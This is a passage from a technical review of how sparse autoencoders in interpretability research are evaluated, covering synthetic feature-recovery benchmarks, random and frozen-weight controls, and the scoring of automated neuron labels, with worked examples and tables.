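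When feature frequencies varied, all four architectures recovered mostly the common features, because recovering rare ones does little to reduce the loss. Under this distribution, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the rarest half for less than 1%. If the 43% of features that TopK recovered were the most common ones, they would account for about 99% of the activity, and a score weighted by frequency would make TopK look almost perfect. That score would be of little use to someone looking for a rare feature, such as one for deception.

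The architectures rank differently in the two papers. Korznikov and colleagues also trained their four architectures on *SynthSAEBench* and measured the average cosine between true features and their closest latents. With 100 active latents, TopK scored 0.825, JumpReLU 0.499, BatchTopK 0.489 and Matryoshka 0.375. Matryoshka came last, though it had recovered features best for Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. The teams used different training settings and scores, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had also modified the Matryoshka training loss to reduce the number of latents that almost never fire. At least one of the rankings therefore reflects these choices as well as the architecture.

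Korznikov and colleagues go too far in calling TopK's success on their own data an artifact of the simplified setup. Their evidence is that, on a real language model, TopK scored little better than versions of itself with parts frozen at random values. But their main argument is that the usual scores on real models can't show whether an autoencoder has learned the true features. If that is right, those scores can't show that TopK lost its advantage in recovering them either.

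### Supervised dictionaries on a real model

Results from artificial activations may not hold for real models. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) avoided this objection by using GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier research had traced how the model does this and suggested that three attributes matter: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of them comes first.

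The researchers used these attributes to build a supervised dictionary. The direction for "the answer is Mary" is the average activation on prompts where that is true, minus the average over all prompts:

u(Mary) = average of h where the answer is Mary − average of h

If these averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), the direction is (2, 0). To change the answer from Mary to Alex, the researchers subtract u(Mary) from an activation and add u(Alex). They then check whether the model predicts the same next word as when they insert the activation from a prompt that really contains Alex. The supervised dictionary passed this check more than 80% of the time for every attribute and every part of the model tested.

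In 2024, researchers had limited success with ordinary sparse autoencoders, even when they trained them only on sentences of this type. They could edit the order of the names but had little success editing the name that was the answer. With autoencoders trained on general text, they often had to change 32 or more latents to have a clear effect. The researchers said they had not tuned the autoencoders exhaustively and that better results might be possible.

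In the final version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) added two newer architectures, TopK and gated autoencoders. Gated autoencoders compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. TopK autoencoders, and to a lesser extent gated ones, were competitive with the supervised dictionary when removing one latent and adding another, as the supervised edits do. The 2024 verdict was based on one architecture with limited tuning.

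The test conditions favored the newer autoencoders. They had trained on the task's own sentences, and they did best when the researchers could choose different latents for each edit by looking at the target activation. An autoencoder with one latent for every combination of names and order could pass such a test without separating the attributes. To guard against this, the researchers also measured how much of the original activation each edit replaced.

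Tuning did not fix one failure of the ordinary autoencoders. At one point in the model, both names affect the answer about equally, but the signal for the name that appears once is slightly stronger. Across a wide range of settings, the autoencoders learned many latents for that name and few for the other. When the researchers weakened the stronger signal, the autoencoders learned more latents for the other name. A small difference in signal strength can therefore hide a feature that matters just as much to the model.

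### How favorable the synthetic cases are

*SynthSAEBench* gives the autoencoders a quarter as many latents as features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend this by arguing that real models probably always have more features than an autoencoder has latents. But the correct directions may then no longer minimize the loss.

Suppose an autoencoder has only one latent for two features. The first feature points along (1, 0) and the second along (0, 1), and the second is never on without the first. When the first is on, the activation is (1, 0) half the time and (1, 1) the other half. A latent along the first feature's true direction reconstructs (1, 0) exactly but has a squared error of 1 on (1, 1), for an average of 0.5. The best single latent has an average error of 0.19, but it points about 32 degrees away from the first feature, a cosine similarity of 0.85. A perfectly trained autoencoder would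 learn this tilted direction, so a better optimizer would not recover the true one.

We can't tell from the supervised probes whether an autoencoder could have done better, because the probes were trained with labels. A method without labels might fail to find the features even if every probe were perfect.

Korznikov and colleagues gave the autoencoder enough latents, but they squeezed more features into each dimension: 32, compared with 21 in *SynthSAEBench*. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, offers a way to judge how much this matters. As O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) explain in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, if at most k of N features are on and their directions are suitably spread out, the number of dimensions needed to recover them is proportional to

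k ln(N/k)

The constant of proportionality depends on the details. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) sets it to 1 in an example with 100 active features out of a million, which gives about 920 dimensions. The table also uses 1 for the two synthetic tests. The table's results are rough estimates that don't come from either of the papers behind the tests, and the right constants are unknown.

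| | Korznikov and colleagues | *SynthSAEBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Features, N | 3,200 | 16,384 |
| Active on average, k | 20 | 34 |
| k ln(N/k) | about 101 | about 210 |
| Dimensions available | 100 | 768 |
| Latents per feature | 1 | 0.25 |
| Features independent? | Yes | No |

By this estimate, *SynthSAEBench* has more than three times as many dimensions as it needs, while Korznikov and colleagues' test has only just enough. Many of their activations need more than the test has, because the number of active features varies. An activation with 25 active features would need about 121 dimensions. Their test is easier than *SynthSAEBench* in that its features are independent and the autoencoder has enough latents, but harder in that its features are more crowded.

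A second rough estimate avoids the unknown constant. Two random directions in D dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√D. When a latent reads a feature along its true direction, k − 1 other features of equal strength therefore add noise with a standard deviation of about √((k − 1)/D) times the feature's own strength. This ratio is 0.44 for Korznikov and colleagues and 0.21 for *SynthSAEBench*. If the noise is roughly bell-shaped, a latent with the true direction and the best possible threshold would reach an F1 of about 0.36 in the first test and about 0.9 for a feature of average frequency in the second.

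Korznikov and colleagues' data would therefore be an unfair test of whether latents fire at the right times. But they scored only the directions, and TopK's 99.9% shows that an autoencoder can learn nearly all of those from data in which every feature is equally frequent. Crowding alone therefore can't explain why the other three architectures failed on that data.

These formulas are easy to overinterpret. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that reads back every combination of active features needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of active features. The version of this formula used by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, again with a constant of 1, would require about 2,000 dimensions for *SynthSAEBench*. Linear probes did well on that benchmark with 768 dimensions because the task was only to tell whether a feature was on or off in typical activations.

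Both tests also assume that every feature is a single direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* reports that when the planted features were shapes instead, autoencoders captured the space containing a shape only within a certain range of sparsity.

### When theory predicts recovery

Recovery involves two problems: learning the features' directions, and working out which features are active in an input when the true directions are known.

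For the first problem, O'Neill and colleagues proved that an ordinary encoder, with one linear map and a simple nonlinear step, must do worse than the best possible method when two or more features are active at once. This holds even when compressed sensing guarantees that perfect recovery is possible. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also argues that the usual encoder is too simple.

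A better encoder doesn't solve the second problem, as Matching Pursuit showed. Barin-Pacela and colleagues separated the two problems by oracle substitution, supplying the true directions and using an iterative algorithm to work out which features were active in each input. Recovery was almost perfect at every size they tried, even for combinations of features that had not occurred in training. When they gave the same algorithm the directions an autoencoder had learned, it fell short of that result. The learned directions were the bottleneck, and many were far from the true ones. An older method of learning directions did better on small problems, but it also failed when there were many features.

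Autoencoders provably succeed under some conditions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that an autoencoder with at least as many latents as features can recover the features exactly if they are so sparse that almost never more than one is active. When the numbers of latents and features are equal, this is also the only solution. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a result that allows several active features per input, provided that the feature directions are nearly perpendicular and there are at least as many data points as features.

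Cui and colleagues find that when more features are active, the recovered strengths can be wrong even if the directions are right. In their example, two features point in opposite directions and have strengths of 1.0 and 0.8. They mostly cancel, so the autoencoder recovers strengths of 0.2 and 0. MCC would be perfect on this example, but the second feature would count as missed in F1.

These results don't transfer directly to the synthetic tests. Cui and colleagues assume that no two directions have a positive cosine, whereas about half of all pairs of random directions do. Their autoencoder also uses the same weights for encoding and decoding. Neither test is close to having one feature active at a time, since the averages are 20 and 34.

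Even in ideal conditions, a low loss doesn't guarantee that a sparse autoencoder has recovered the known features. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) built an autoencoder that had almost no reconstruction error, but its latents matched none of the four planted features.

They also describe how training can get stuck. Suppose there are two latents and two features that never occur together. One latent fires for both features and reconstructs each as the average of the two, while the other never fires. Using one latent per feature would reconstruct both perfectly, but small changes to the encoder alone or the decoder alone don't reduce the error, so gradient descent can stay at the worse solution. Tang and colleagues improved recovery by fixing some of the learned directions to known true ones, which requires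 already knowing a few true directions.

Some failures may happen because training stopped too early. In a small experiment on superposition, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports that networks seemed to make features share dimensions even when there were enough dimensions for each to have its own. This happened because rare features had appeared in too few training batches. The same problem might affect Korznikov and colleagues' rarest features, since each was on in only about three of every million inputs.

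### What has failed

The failures in these experiments count against particular architectures and training recipes more than against sparse autoencoders as a whole.

The clearest case is the test with equal frequencies. BatchTopK and TopK autoencoders have encoder and decoder weights of the same form, so they could hold the same dictionary. TopK learned nearly all the true directions from the same data, while BatchTopK learned only three, so BatchTopK's training failed to find a solution that its weights could represent. This refutes the claim that BatchTopK recovers independent linear features when trained this way, but a different learning rate, starting point or schedule might change the result.

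The loss may be a more general cause, because it rewards reconstruction, and rare or weak features contribute little to that. This is consistent with the results: all the architectures did poorly on rare features, and the ordinary autoencoders on GPT-2 Small missed a slightly weaker signal that the model used. Longer training could still help with the rare features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is the architectures and their training, because their data satisfied the linear representation hypothesis perfectly. Their results do rule out nonlinear features as an explanation for the errors. But they don't show how much of the remaining error comes from having too few latents, which would shift the learned directions away from the true ones even with perfect training.

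To reject the whole approach, researchers would have to show that no practical method can learn the directions without labels. The best evidence for this so far is that both autoencoders and the older method failed on Barin-Pacela and colleagues' larger problems, but this covers only the methods they tried. TopK's success with 3,200 features suggests that a practical method may exist.

Starting training from the true directions instead of random ones could help locate the fault. If the autoencoder moves away from the true directions and its loss falls, the wrong answer has a lower loss than the right one, and the remedy is a different loss or more latents. If it stays where it started, the right answer is at least stable, and ordinary training fails because it never reaches that answer.

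## When sparse autoencoders pass: random controls and causal checks

Since the true features of a real language model are unknown, researchers judge a sparse autoencoder by how well it reconstructs activations, whether its latents are easy to label, whether a few latents reveal a concept, and whether changing latents edits a fact cleanly. Sparse autoencoders often score well, but a good score is evidence that training found meaningful features only if an autoencoder that couldn't have found them would score lower.

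### Three partly frozen autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues built controls by keeping one part of an autoencoder at or near its random starting values and training the rest as usual:

- In the frozen decoder, the directions stay random. The encoder learns when to use each one and how strongly.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction may turn until its cosine with its starting direction falls to 0.8. After every training step, the researchers move any direction that has gone further back to this limit.
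- In the frozen encoder, the weights that decide what each latent responds to stay random. The autoencoder learns only the directions and the thresholds for firing.

They compared these controls with ordinary autoencoders, mainly on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Each autoencoder had 73,728 latents, with about 160 active at a time in the main comparison. The controls scored 0.87 on labels, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained BatchTopK autoencoder. On sparse probing with one latent, the controls scored 0.69 and the trained autoencoder scored 0.72. On causal editing, measured with RAVEL, the controls scored 0.73 and the trained autoencoder scored 0.72. The researchers conclude that these scores can't establish that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the scores, not of sparse autoencoders.

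No single control produced all of these matches. The table gives averages over three seeds.

| BatchTopK autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

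The soft-frozen decoder matched the trained autoencoder on editing and nearly matched it on labels, but did worse on probing. The probing score of 0.69 came from the frozen decoder, whose directions weren't purely random either. The researchers drew them to favor the directions in which real activations vary most. With directions drawn evenly, the score was 0.67.

### How much a soft-frozen decoder can learn

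A cosine of 0.8 allows each direction to turn by about 37 degrees. Let s be the starting direction and t a target at right angles to it, both of length 1. The direction

d = 0.8s + 0.6t

also has length 1. Its cosine with s is 0.8, so it respects the limit, and its cosine with t is 0.6.

Nearly every target is close to this case. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√2304, or 0.02, with any given target. Training can therefore raise the cosine to about 0.6. The closest of the 73,728 starting directions would have a cosine of roughly 0.09 with the target, and training could raise that to about 0.67 by turning it 37 degrees toward the target.

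Korznikov and colleagues argue that the soft-frozen decoder is very unlikely to align with real features. They calculate that a given feature has a chance below 10⁻³¹⁵ of lying within reach of any starting direction. But this calculation covers only exact matches, and tens of thousands of features could still each have a latent with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to it.

The researchers also tried stricter limits. The last row of the table is a fully frozen decoder with evenly drawn directions.

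| Lowest cosine allowed with the start | Highest cosine with a target at right angles | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

A limit of 0.95 lets each direction turn by only 18 degrees, yet that turn closes about three quarters of the gap in editing between the frozen decoder and the trained one. The control's success at editing therefore depends heavily on how training changes its directions. Even so, a good editing score evidently doesn't require accurate directions, which is a problem for anyone who reads each latent as one concept.

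Ordinary autoencoders may also stay close to their starting directions early in training. In one JumpReLU autoencoder, the cosines with the starting directions were still concentrated near 0.8 after 10% of training, when it already explained 82% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end. A soft-frozen decoder is therefore more like an autoencoder stopped early than one that has learned nothing.

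### Choosing the control that fits the score

Chanin's shuffling test showed that sparse probing and label scores depend only on when latents fire, so a frozen decoder, which has a fully trained encoder, is a poor control for them. A frozen encoder is a better control, and the trained autoencoder clearly beats it, scoring 0.849 against 0.731 on sparse probing with five latents. This gap is close to the one Chanin found between a trained autoencoder and one with random weights. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents had label scores above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5.

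Editing also depends on the directions. Fully frozen decoders scored between 0.57 and 0.62 in the main runs, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for trained autoencoders. Frozen decoders are a much tougher control than shuffled directions, which scored 0.29 in Chanin's audit. This is probably because an encoder can learn to work with random directions but can't adapt to directions swapped after training.

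The editing results from other layers and models are less informative. At layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, trained autoencoders scored 0.51 to 0.53 and the controls 0.48 to 0.52. RAVEL averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving others alone, so an edit that did nothing would score 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5. Neither group did much better than that, so the trained autoencoders had little success for the controls to match.

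Random variation also makes some of the matches hard to interpret. The gap of 0.03 on single-latent probing could be due to chance, since a difference between two single runs must be at least 0.035 to be reliable, according to Chanin's data. Korznikov and colleagues used three seeds for each autoencoder and found that trained autoencoders did significantly better than the controls in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Three seeds are too few to rule out a modest advantage for training in the remaining comparisons.

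### Autoencoders on untrained transformers

Another control randomizes the language model instead of the autoencoder. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. Some of these versions were the models before training, while others had random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones.

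Label scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped in the largest model, but the randomized versions scored lower in the smallest. As a further control, the researchers gave a trained model a new random vector for every token, so the same word never had the same vector twice. Label scores then fell almost to chance.

This suggests that the randomized models scored well because they still received a consistent vector for each word. Suppose an input is x = Dz + ε, where z lists a few active features, the columns of D are their directions, and ε is noise. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

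Wx = (WD)z + Wε

which is again a sum of a few directions plus noise. An autoencoder can find these directions even though the network has learned nothing. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random layers can make their inputs look even sparser, but they leave open which effect explains their results.

Many of the latents from the randomized models fired on a single word, such as "trainers", "papers" or "tasks". A commenter in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* argues that this explains the similar scores, because "activates on this word" is the easiest kind of label to write and to check. The commenter also points out that Anthropic ran a similar control on a one-layer model in 2023. That control also produced many single-word features, along with others that the researchers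 couldn't make sense of.

Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity is spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the latent's activation that falls on token t in its strongest examples. A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose in deeper layers, but in randomized models it did not. Trained models also had latents that combined high entropy with high label scores. Comparing label scores only among high-entropy latents would therefore be a better test than comparing the overall averages.

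The first version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The revised title makes a narrower claim about the scores, which the evidence supports better. A random transformer does represent the current input word, so an autoencoder can correctly find single-word features there. But a high average label score doesn't prove that the autoencoder has found something the model learned.

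### Latents that match a feature but never fire

A latent can point in the right direction without responding to the feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, an audit from July 2026, tested this on a tiny artificial network that had to fit 32 features into 8 dimensions and kept 22 of them. The audit compared two TopK autoencoders with 128 latents each, a good one with four latents active at a time and a degraded one with thirteen.

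For each of the 22 features, the audit took the latent whose direction best matched the feature's, ignoring sign. It then set that latent to zero on inputs containing only that feature and measured how much the network's output changed.

According to the abstract, up to 77% of the features that passed a cosine threshold of 0.90 had no causal effect in the degraded autoencoder, compared with 9% in the good one. The 77% is misleading because it refers to 17 of all 22 best matches, and only one of those 17 had passed the threshold. In a repeat run with tighter control over the computation, 3 of the 18 passing matches (17%) had no causal effect in the degraded autoencoder, compared with 2 of 22 (9%) in the good one.

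The degraded autoencoder's results are also unstable. With the same settings, it recovered about 11% of the features in the original runs and 82% in the repeat. This difference is far larger than the variation between seeds in the original runs.

In all these cases, "no causal effect" meant that the latent never fired, so setting it to zero changed nothing. The five cases in the repeat run had the same cause. The network had stored two features in opposite directions, such as (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the autoencoder had learned one latent along (1, 0). If the sign is ignored, this latent matches both features perfectly, but it fires only for the first because the encoder sets negative values to zero. This is partly a fault in the matching. A score that took the sign into account would not match the latent to the second feature, and one-to-one pairing, as in MCC, would not match it to both.

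Forcing these latents to a negative value still changed the missing feature's output 143 to 310 times as much as the average other feature's. Someone could therefore use such a latent to steer the network toward a feature that the latent would never detect.

A check on GPT-2 Small covered 83 concepts at one layer. With the threshold lowered to 0.5, seven concepts had a matching latent, and one of the seven latents never fired. That result is compatible with a true rate of such latents anywhere from under 1% to about 58%, so the audit's rates are weak evidence about large models. The check itself is more useful, because running the encoder on examples of a feature takes almost no compute.

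### Averages that hide the busiest latents

Most scores weight all latents equally, although a few latents account for much of the activity. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, ranked latents by their average share of total activation. They then tested whether a language model could use each latent's label to order three passages by how strongly the latent fired.

Across more than 600 autoencoders, the model got the order exactly right 61.8% of the time for the most active quarter of latents and 64.1% for the others, compared with 17% for guessing. The gap between the two groups is small and did not appear in JumpReLU or gated autoencoders, but it persisted when the researchers matched latents by how often they fire. They found a similar pattern in synthetic data with known concepts, where they didn't need a language model as a judge. Running frozen controls through this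 test would show how much of the 61.8% depends on learned features.

Zhang and Wang also give an example of latents that pass a causal check but could still be misinterpreted. In an autoencoder for Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessive words such as "whose". They rarely fire together, but their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74. Adding either direction to the activations made the model more likely to produce "aim". A latent can therefore affect the output without being a separate feature.

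With tens of thousands of latents, some will also match a concept by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, gave each latent its own random control: a decoy with the same correlations to the other latents but no additional information about the labels. A classifier for positive and negative movie reviews received both. Each latent's score was

W = |β| − |β′|

where β is the classifier's weight on the latent and β′ its weight on the decoy. Since a useless latent should lose to its decoy about as often as it wins, the number of strongly negative scores gives an estimate of the false discoveries among the strongly positive ones.

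Of the 512 most active latents, 129 passed with a target of at most 10% false discoveries. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, but a latent can also fail because the data are too limited or because it represents something unrelated to sentiment. The experiment used only one layer of a small model.

### What a pass shows after each control

| Control or check | What beating or passing it supports | What it leaves open |
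|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | Learning the directions improves the score | Whether they are the network's own features |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Larger turns improve the score further | The same; a tie doesn't show that nothing was learned |
| Frozen encoder | Learning when to fire improves the score | Whether the latents reflect the model or just the text |
| Untrained transformer | The score depends on something the model learned | Whether the model uses it |
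| Decoy latents | The latent carries information about the label beyond what chance would explain | Whether the latent has any effect on the output |
| Firing check | The latent responds when the feature is present | Whether it also responds to other things |
| Setting the latent to zero | The latent's activity affects the output | Whether it is one feature, part of one, or several merged |

An autoencoder could pass every row with a latent that merges two features because they usually occur together. The latent's direction and firing pattern would be learned, the latent would depend on the trained model, and removing it would change the output. To expose the error, a tester needs inputs with only one of the two features.

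## Testing automated neuron labels

A latent is of little use to researchers until they know what it responds to. Autoencoders can have millions of latents, so language models usually write the labels that describe them. Korznikov and colleagues found that labels for partly frozen autoencoders score nearly as well as labels for trained ones, so a high average score is weak evidence of an autoencoder's quality. Researchers also use these scores to judge the labels, but a low score is hard to interpret because the problem could be the latent, the label, the model that applies the label, or the score itself.

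### How labels get their scores

The labeler is the model that writes a unit's label, and the scorer is the model that uses the label to predict where the unit fires in new passages.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. For each neuron, GPT-4 read the 20 passages with the strongest activations out of 50,000, according to Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*. GPT-4 then acted as the scorer and predicted the neuron's activation on every token. The simulation score is the correlation between the predictions p and the true activations a:

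r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²)

The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly with the activations, and about 0 if they are unrelated. OpenAI reported that the vast majority of labels scored poorly, although more than 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8. Recent work such as *NeuronScope* (2026) still uses this score.

Simulation is expensive because it needs a prediction for every token. In July 2024 the research group EleutherAI described two cheaper scores. In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and decides which ones activate the latent. In fuzzing, the scorer reads passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the latent activates on those tokens. EleutherAI estimated that scoring a million latents with GPT-4o mini would cost $125 by detection or fuzzing and $4,700 by simulation.

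EleutherAI's detection test used 50 activating passages, drawn from all levels of activation strength, and 20 random silent ones. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of activating and silent passages that the scorer classified correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

### A label that is too broad

EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose it fires on 40 of 10,000 passages, 30 with "don't stop" and 10 with "won't stop". Another 160 passages contain "stop" in other contexts, and the rest don't contain the word. The table shows how three labels would do if the scorer applied each perfectly.

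| Label | Recall | Precision | F1 | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 40/40 = 100% | 40/40 = 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "stop" | 40/40 = 100% | 40/200 = 20% | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 30/40 = 75% | 30/30 = 100% | 0.86 | 0.88 |

When the broad label predicts that the latent fires, it is wrong four times out of five, yet its detection score is nearly perfect. Only 1.6% of the silent passages contain "stop", so a random sample of 20 will usually include none that do. The broad label therefore scores higher than the narrow one on detection but lower on F1.

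Simulation can have the same fault. Because neurons fire rarely, Bills and colleagues also reported "top-and-random" scores, which combine the most strongly activating passages with random ones. If each passage in the example counts as 1 or 0, the label "stop" has a correlation of 0.44 over all 10,000 passages, but about 0.98 on a set with equal numbers of activating and random passages.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited the GPT-4 labels and found this problem in practice. Among the 0.6% of neurons whose labels GPT-4 itself rated highest, the labels had a precision of only 0.64.

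*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tested 18 scores by spoiling the labels in two ways. The missing labels test removes half of the correct positive labels, and the extra labels test adds false ones until the number of positive labels doubles. To pass, a score had to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons in every version of both tests. Only five scores passed: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Balanced accuracy failed the extra labels test, as did correlation when computed with top-and-random sampling.

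Balanced accuracy fails on rare features. If a unit fires on a share q of all passages, doubling the positives adds false alarms on q/(1 − q) of the silent ones, so balanced accuracy falls by

q / (2(1 − q))

For a unit that fires on one passage in a thousand, this is a drop of only 0.0005, but F1 falls from 1 to 0.67 however rare the unit is.

Testing on ordinary text avoids this sampling problem but can take a lot of data. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a bound on the error when a tester estimates AUROC from n random inputs. With probability 1 − δ, the error is at most

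√(ln(2/δ) / (2q(1 − q)n))

where q is how often the concept occurs. For a concept that occurs once in a thousand inputs, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 740,000 inputs. The real error may be smaller, but a tester with a few dozen random passages has no such guarantee.

An easier remedy is to choose silent passages that an overly broad label would get wrong. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to 50 passages on which the latent is silent but another latent with a similar direction fires. In the example above, if every silent passage contained "stop", the broad label's detection score would fall to 0.5.

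A scorer can also do well without interpreting the label. Suppose one passage has activations of 8, 0, 0 and 0 on its four tokens, and another has zero activation throughout. If a scorer predicts "high" for every token in the first passage and "low" for every token in the second, its predictions have a correlation of 0.38 with the activations, although it hasn't identified the word that matters. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) proposes two controls. The scorer must beat every simple rule that uses only features such as token positions and marks, and it must lose this advantage when the tester shuffles the labels.

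Fuzzing needs these controls too. In EleutherAI's 2024 version, wrongly marked passages all had the same number of marks (the average over all examples), while the number in correctly marked passages varied. The count alone could therefore be a clue to whether a passage was marked correctly. Giving correct and incorrect examples the same pattern of marks removes that clue.

### Four explanations for a low score

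A different favorable test isolates each of the four possible faults.

| Possible limit | Favorable test | Result that points to this limit |
|---|---|---|
| The unit has no simple description | People or models compare its passages directly, without a label | They can't tell activating passages from silent ones |
| The labeler misses the pattern | Neurons with a known function | The true description scores well but the labeler's doesn't |
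| The scorer can't apply the label | The scorer receives the true description, and a program applies the same description exactly | The program does well but the scorer doesn't |
| The score rewards the wrong thing | The true activations replace the scorer's predictions, and the tester then spoils them | The spoiled predictions score as well as the true ones |

It is best to start with the last row, because a faulty score makes the other tests unreliable. The missing labels and extra labels tests both check the score.

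The third limit affected EleutherAI's fuzzing test in 2024. The scorer mostly failed to recognize wrongly marked passages, even though the wrong marks were on random tokens.

### Neurons with a known function

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known collection of planted neurons. It contains more than 2,000 functions with known descriptions, including 140 that imitate a neuron that responds to one topic. The function for road transport, for example, returns 0.98 for "bus" and almost 0 for "boat". Another 60 respond to either of two topics.

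The language model Vicuna simulates these neurons, so the researchers checked that it did so reliably. Its average response was 0.85 to words that people had associated with a topic and 0.08 to words from other topics.

To score a label, a second model reads it and picks which of three words the neuron responds to, so guessing would score 0.33 on average. The table shows the scores on the topic neurons. In the first condition, the labeler had to think of its own words to test. In the second, it received ten words, two related to the topic and eight unrelated, with the neuron's response to each. In the third, it received the same information and could also test its own words.

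| Labeler | Own words only | Ten given words only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

GPT-4 could usually name the topic once it had two good examples, so most of its failures came from not finding words that activated the neuron. The models tended to start with simple words such as "apple" and "dog", which don't help identify a neuron for arachnids. In the usual procedure, the labeler already has passages that activate the neuron, so this problem matters mainly for agents that choose their own experiments.

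These models are long out of date, but the design is still useful. The researchers also ran an oracle check on the scorer by giving it the true descriptions. A version of Vicuna they had trained for the task matched these descriptions to examples better than GPT-4 did, so they used it as the scorer. One weakness is that Vicuna also simulated the neurons, so the scorer may have used similar criteria for what belongs to a topic.

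The score was also lenient, because a description can get details wrong and still be good enough to pick out one example from three. On functions that rearrange or replace letters, GPT-4's descriptions passed this three-way test 82% of the time, but the code it wrote reproduced the function exactly only 23% of the time.

Tests with planted answers can be too easy. Atkinson and Feucht discuss a method called SASC that recovered 88% of known descriptions. It recovered about 67% when the researchers restricted the text it searched or added a lot of noise. Atkinson and Feucht point out that the searched text came from the same dataset as the descriptions, which may have inflated the results.

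Some real neurons also have a known function. For example, each output neuron of an image classifier stands for a class such as "flamingo". *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tested the scores on neurons like these. Each score was used to rank many pairs of neurons and concepts, and a ranking with all the correct pairs first would get a 1. Correlation reached 0.88 and recall 0.67, but correlation fell to 0.66 with top-and-random sampling.

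### Why experts scored worse than the machines

If expert labels score higher than a model's, the model had room to improve. OpenAI found this in 2023, when human labels scored higher than GPT-4's. If the expert labels score lower, that doesn't show the model has reached the limit, because the experts' labels may not be the best ones for that scorer.

A 2026 study by Parkhamchuk and Payne, done in the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), depends on this distinction. They first checked the labels that Delphi, EleutherAI's labeling software, produced for 50 latents of an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B. They judged 19 of the labels (38%) inadequate. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the input when the latent seemed to be about the model's next word, three were hard to read, and two were factually wrong.

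They then built an AI agent that could invent test sentences, amplify a latent to see how the model's output changed, and revise its label. Human interpretability researchers also wrote labels, using similar tools on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the automated labels and scored all three sets on 27 latents.

| Labeler | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
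|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

(The study's summary compares the experts' 58% on detection with the other two methods' overall averages. The experts' own average is 67.6%.)

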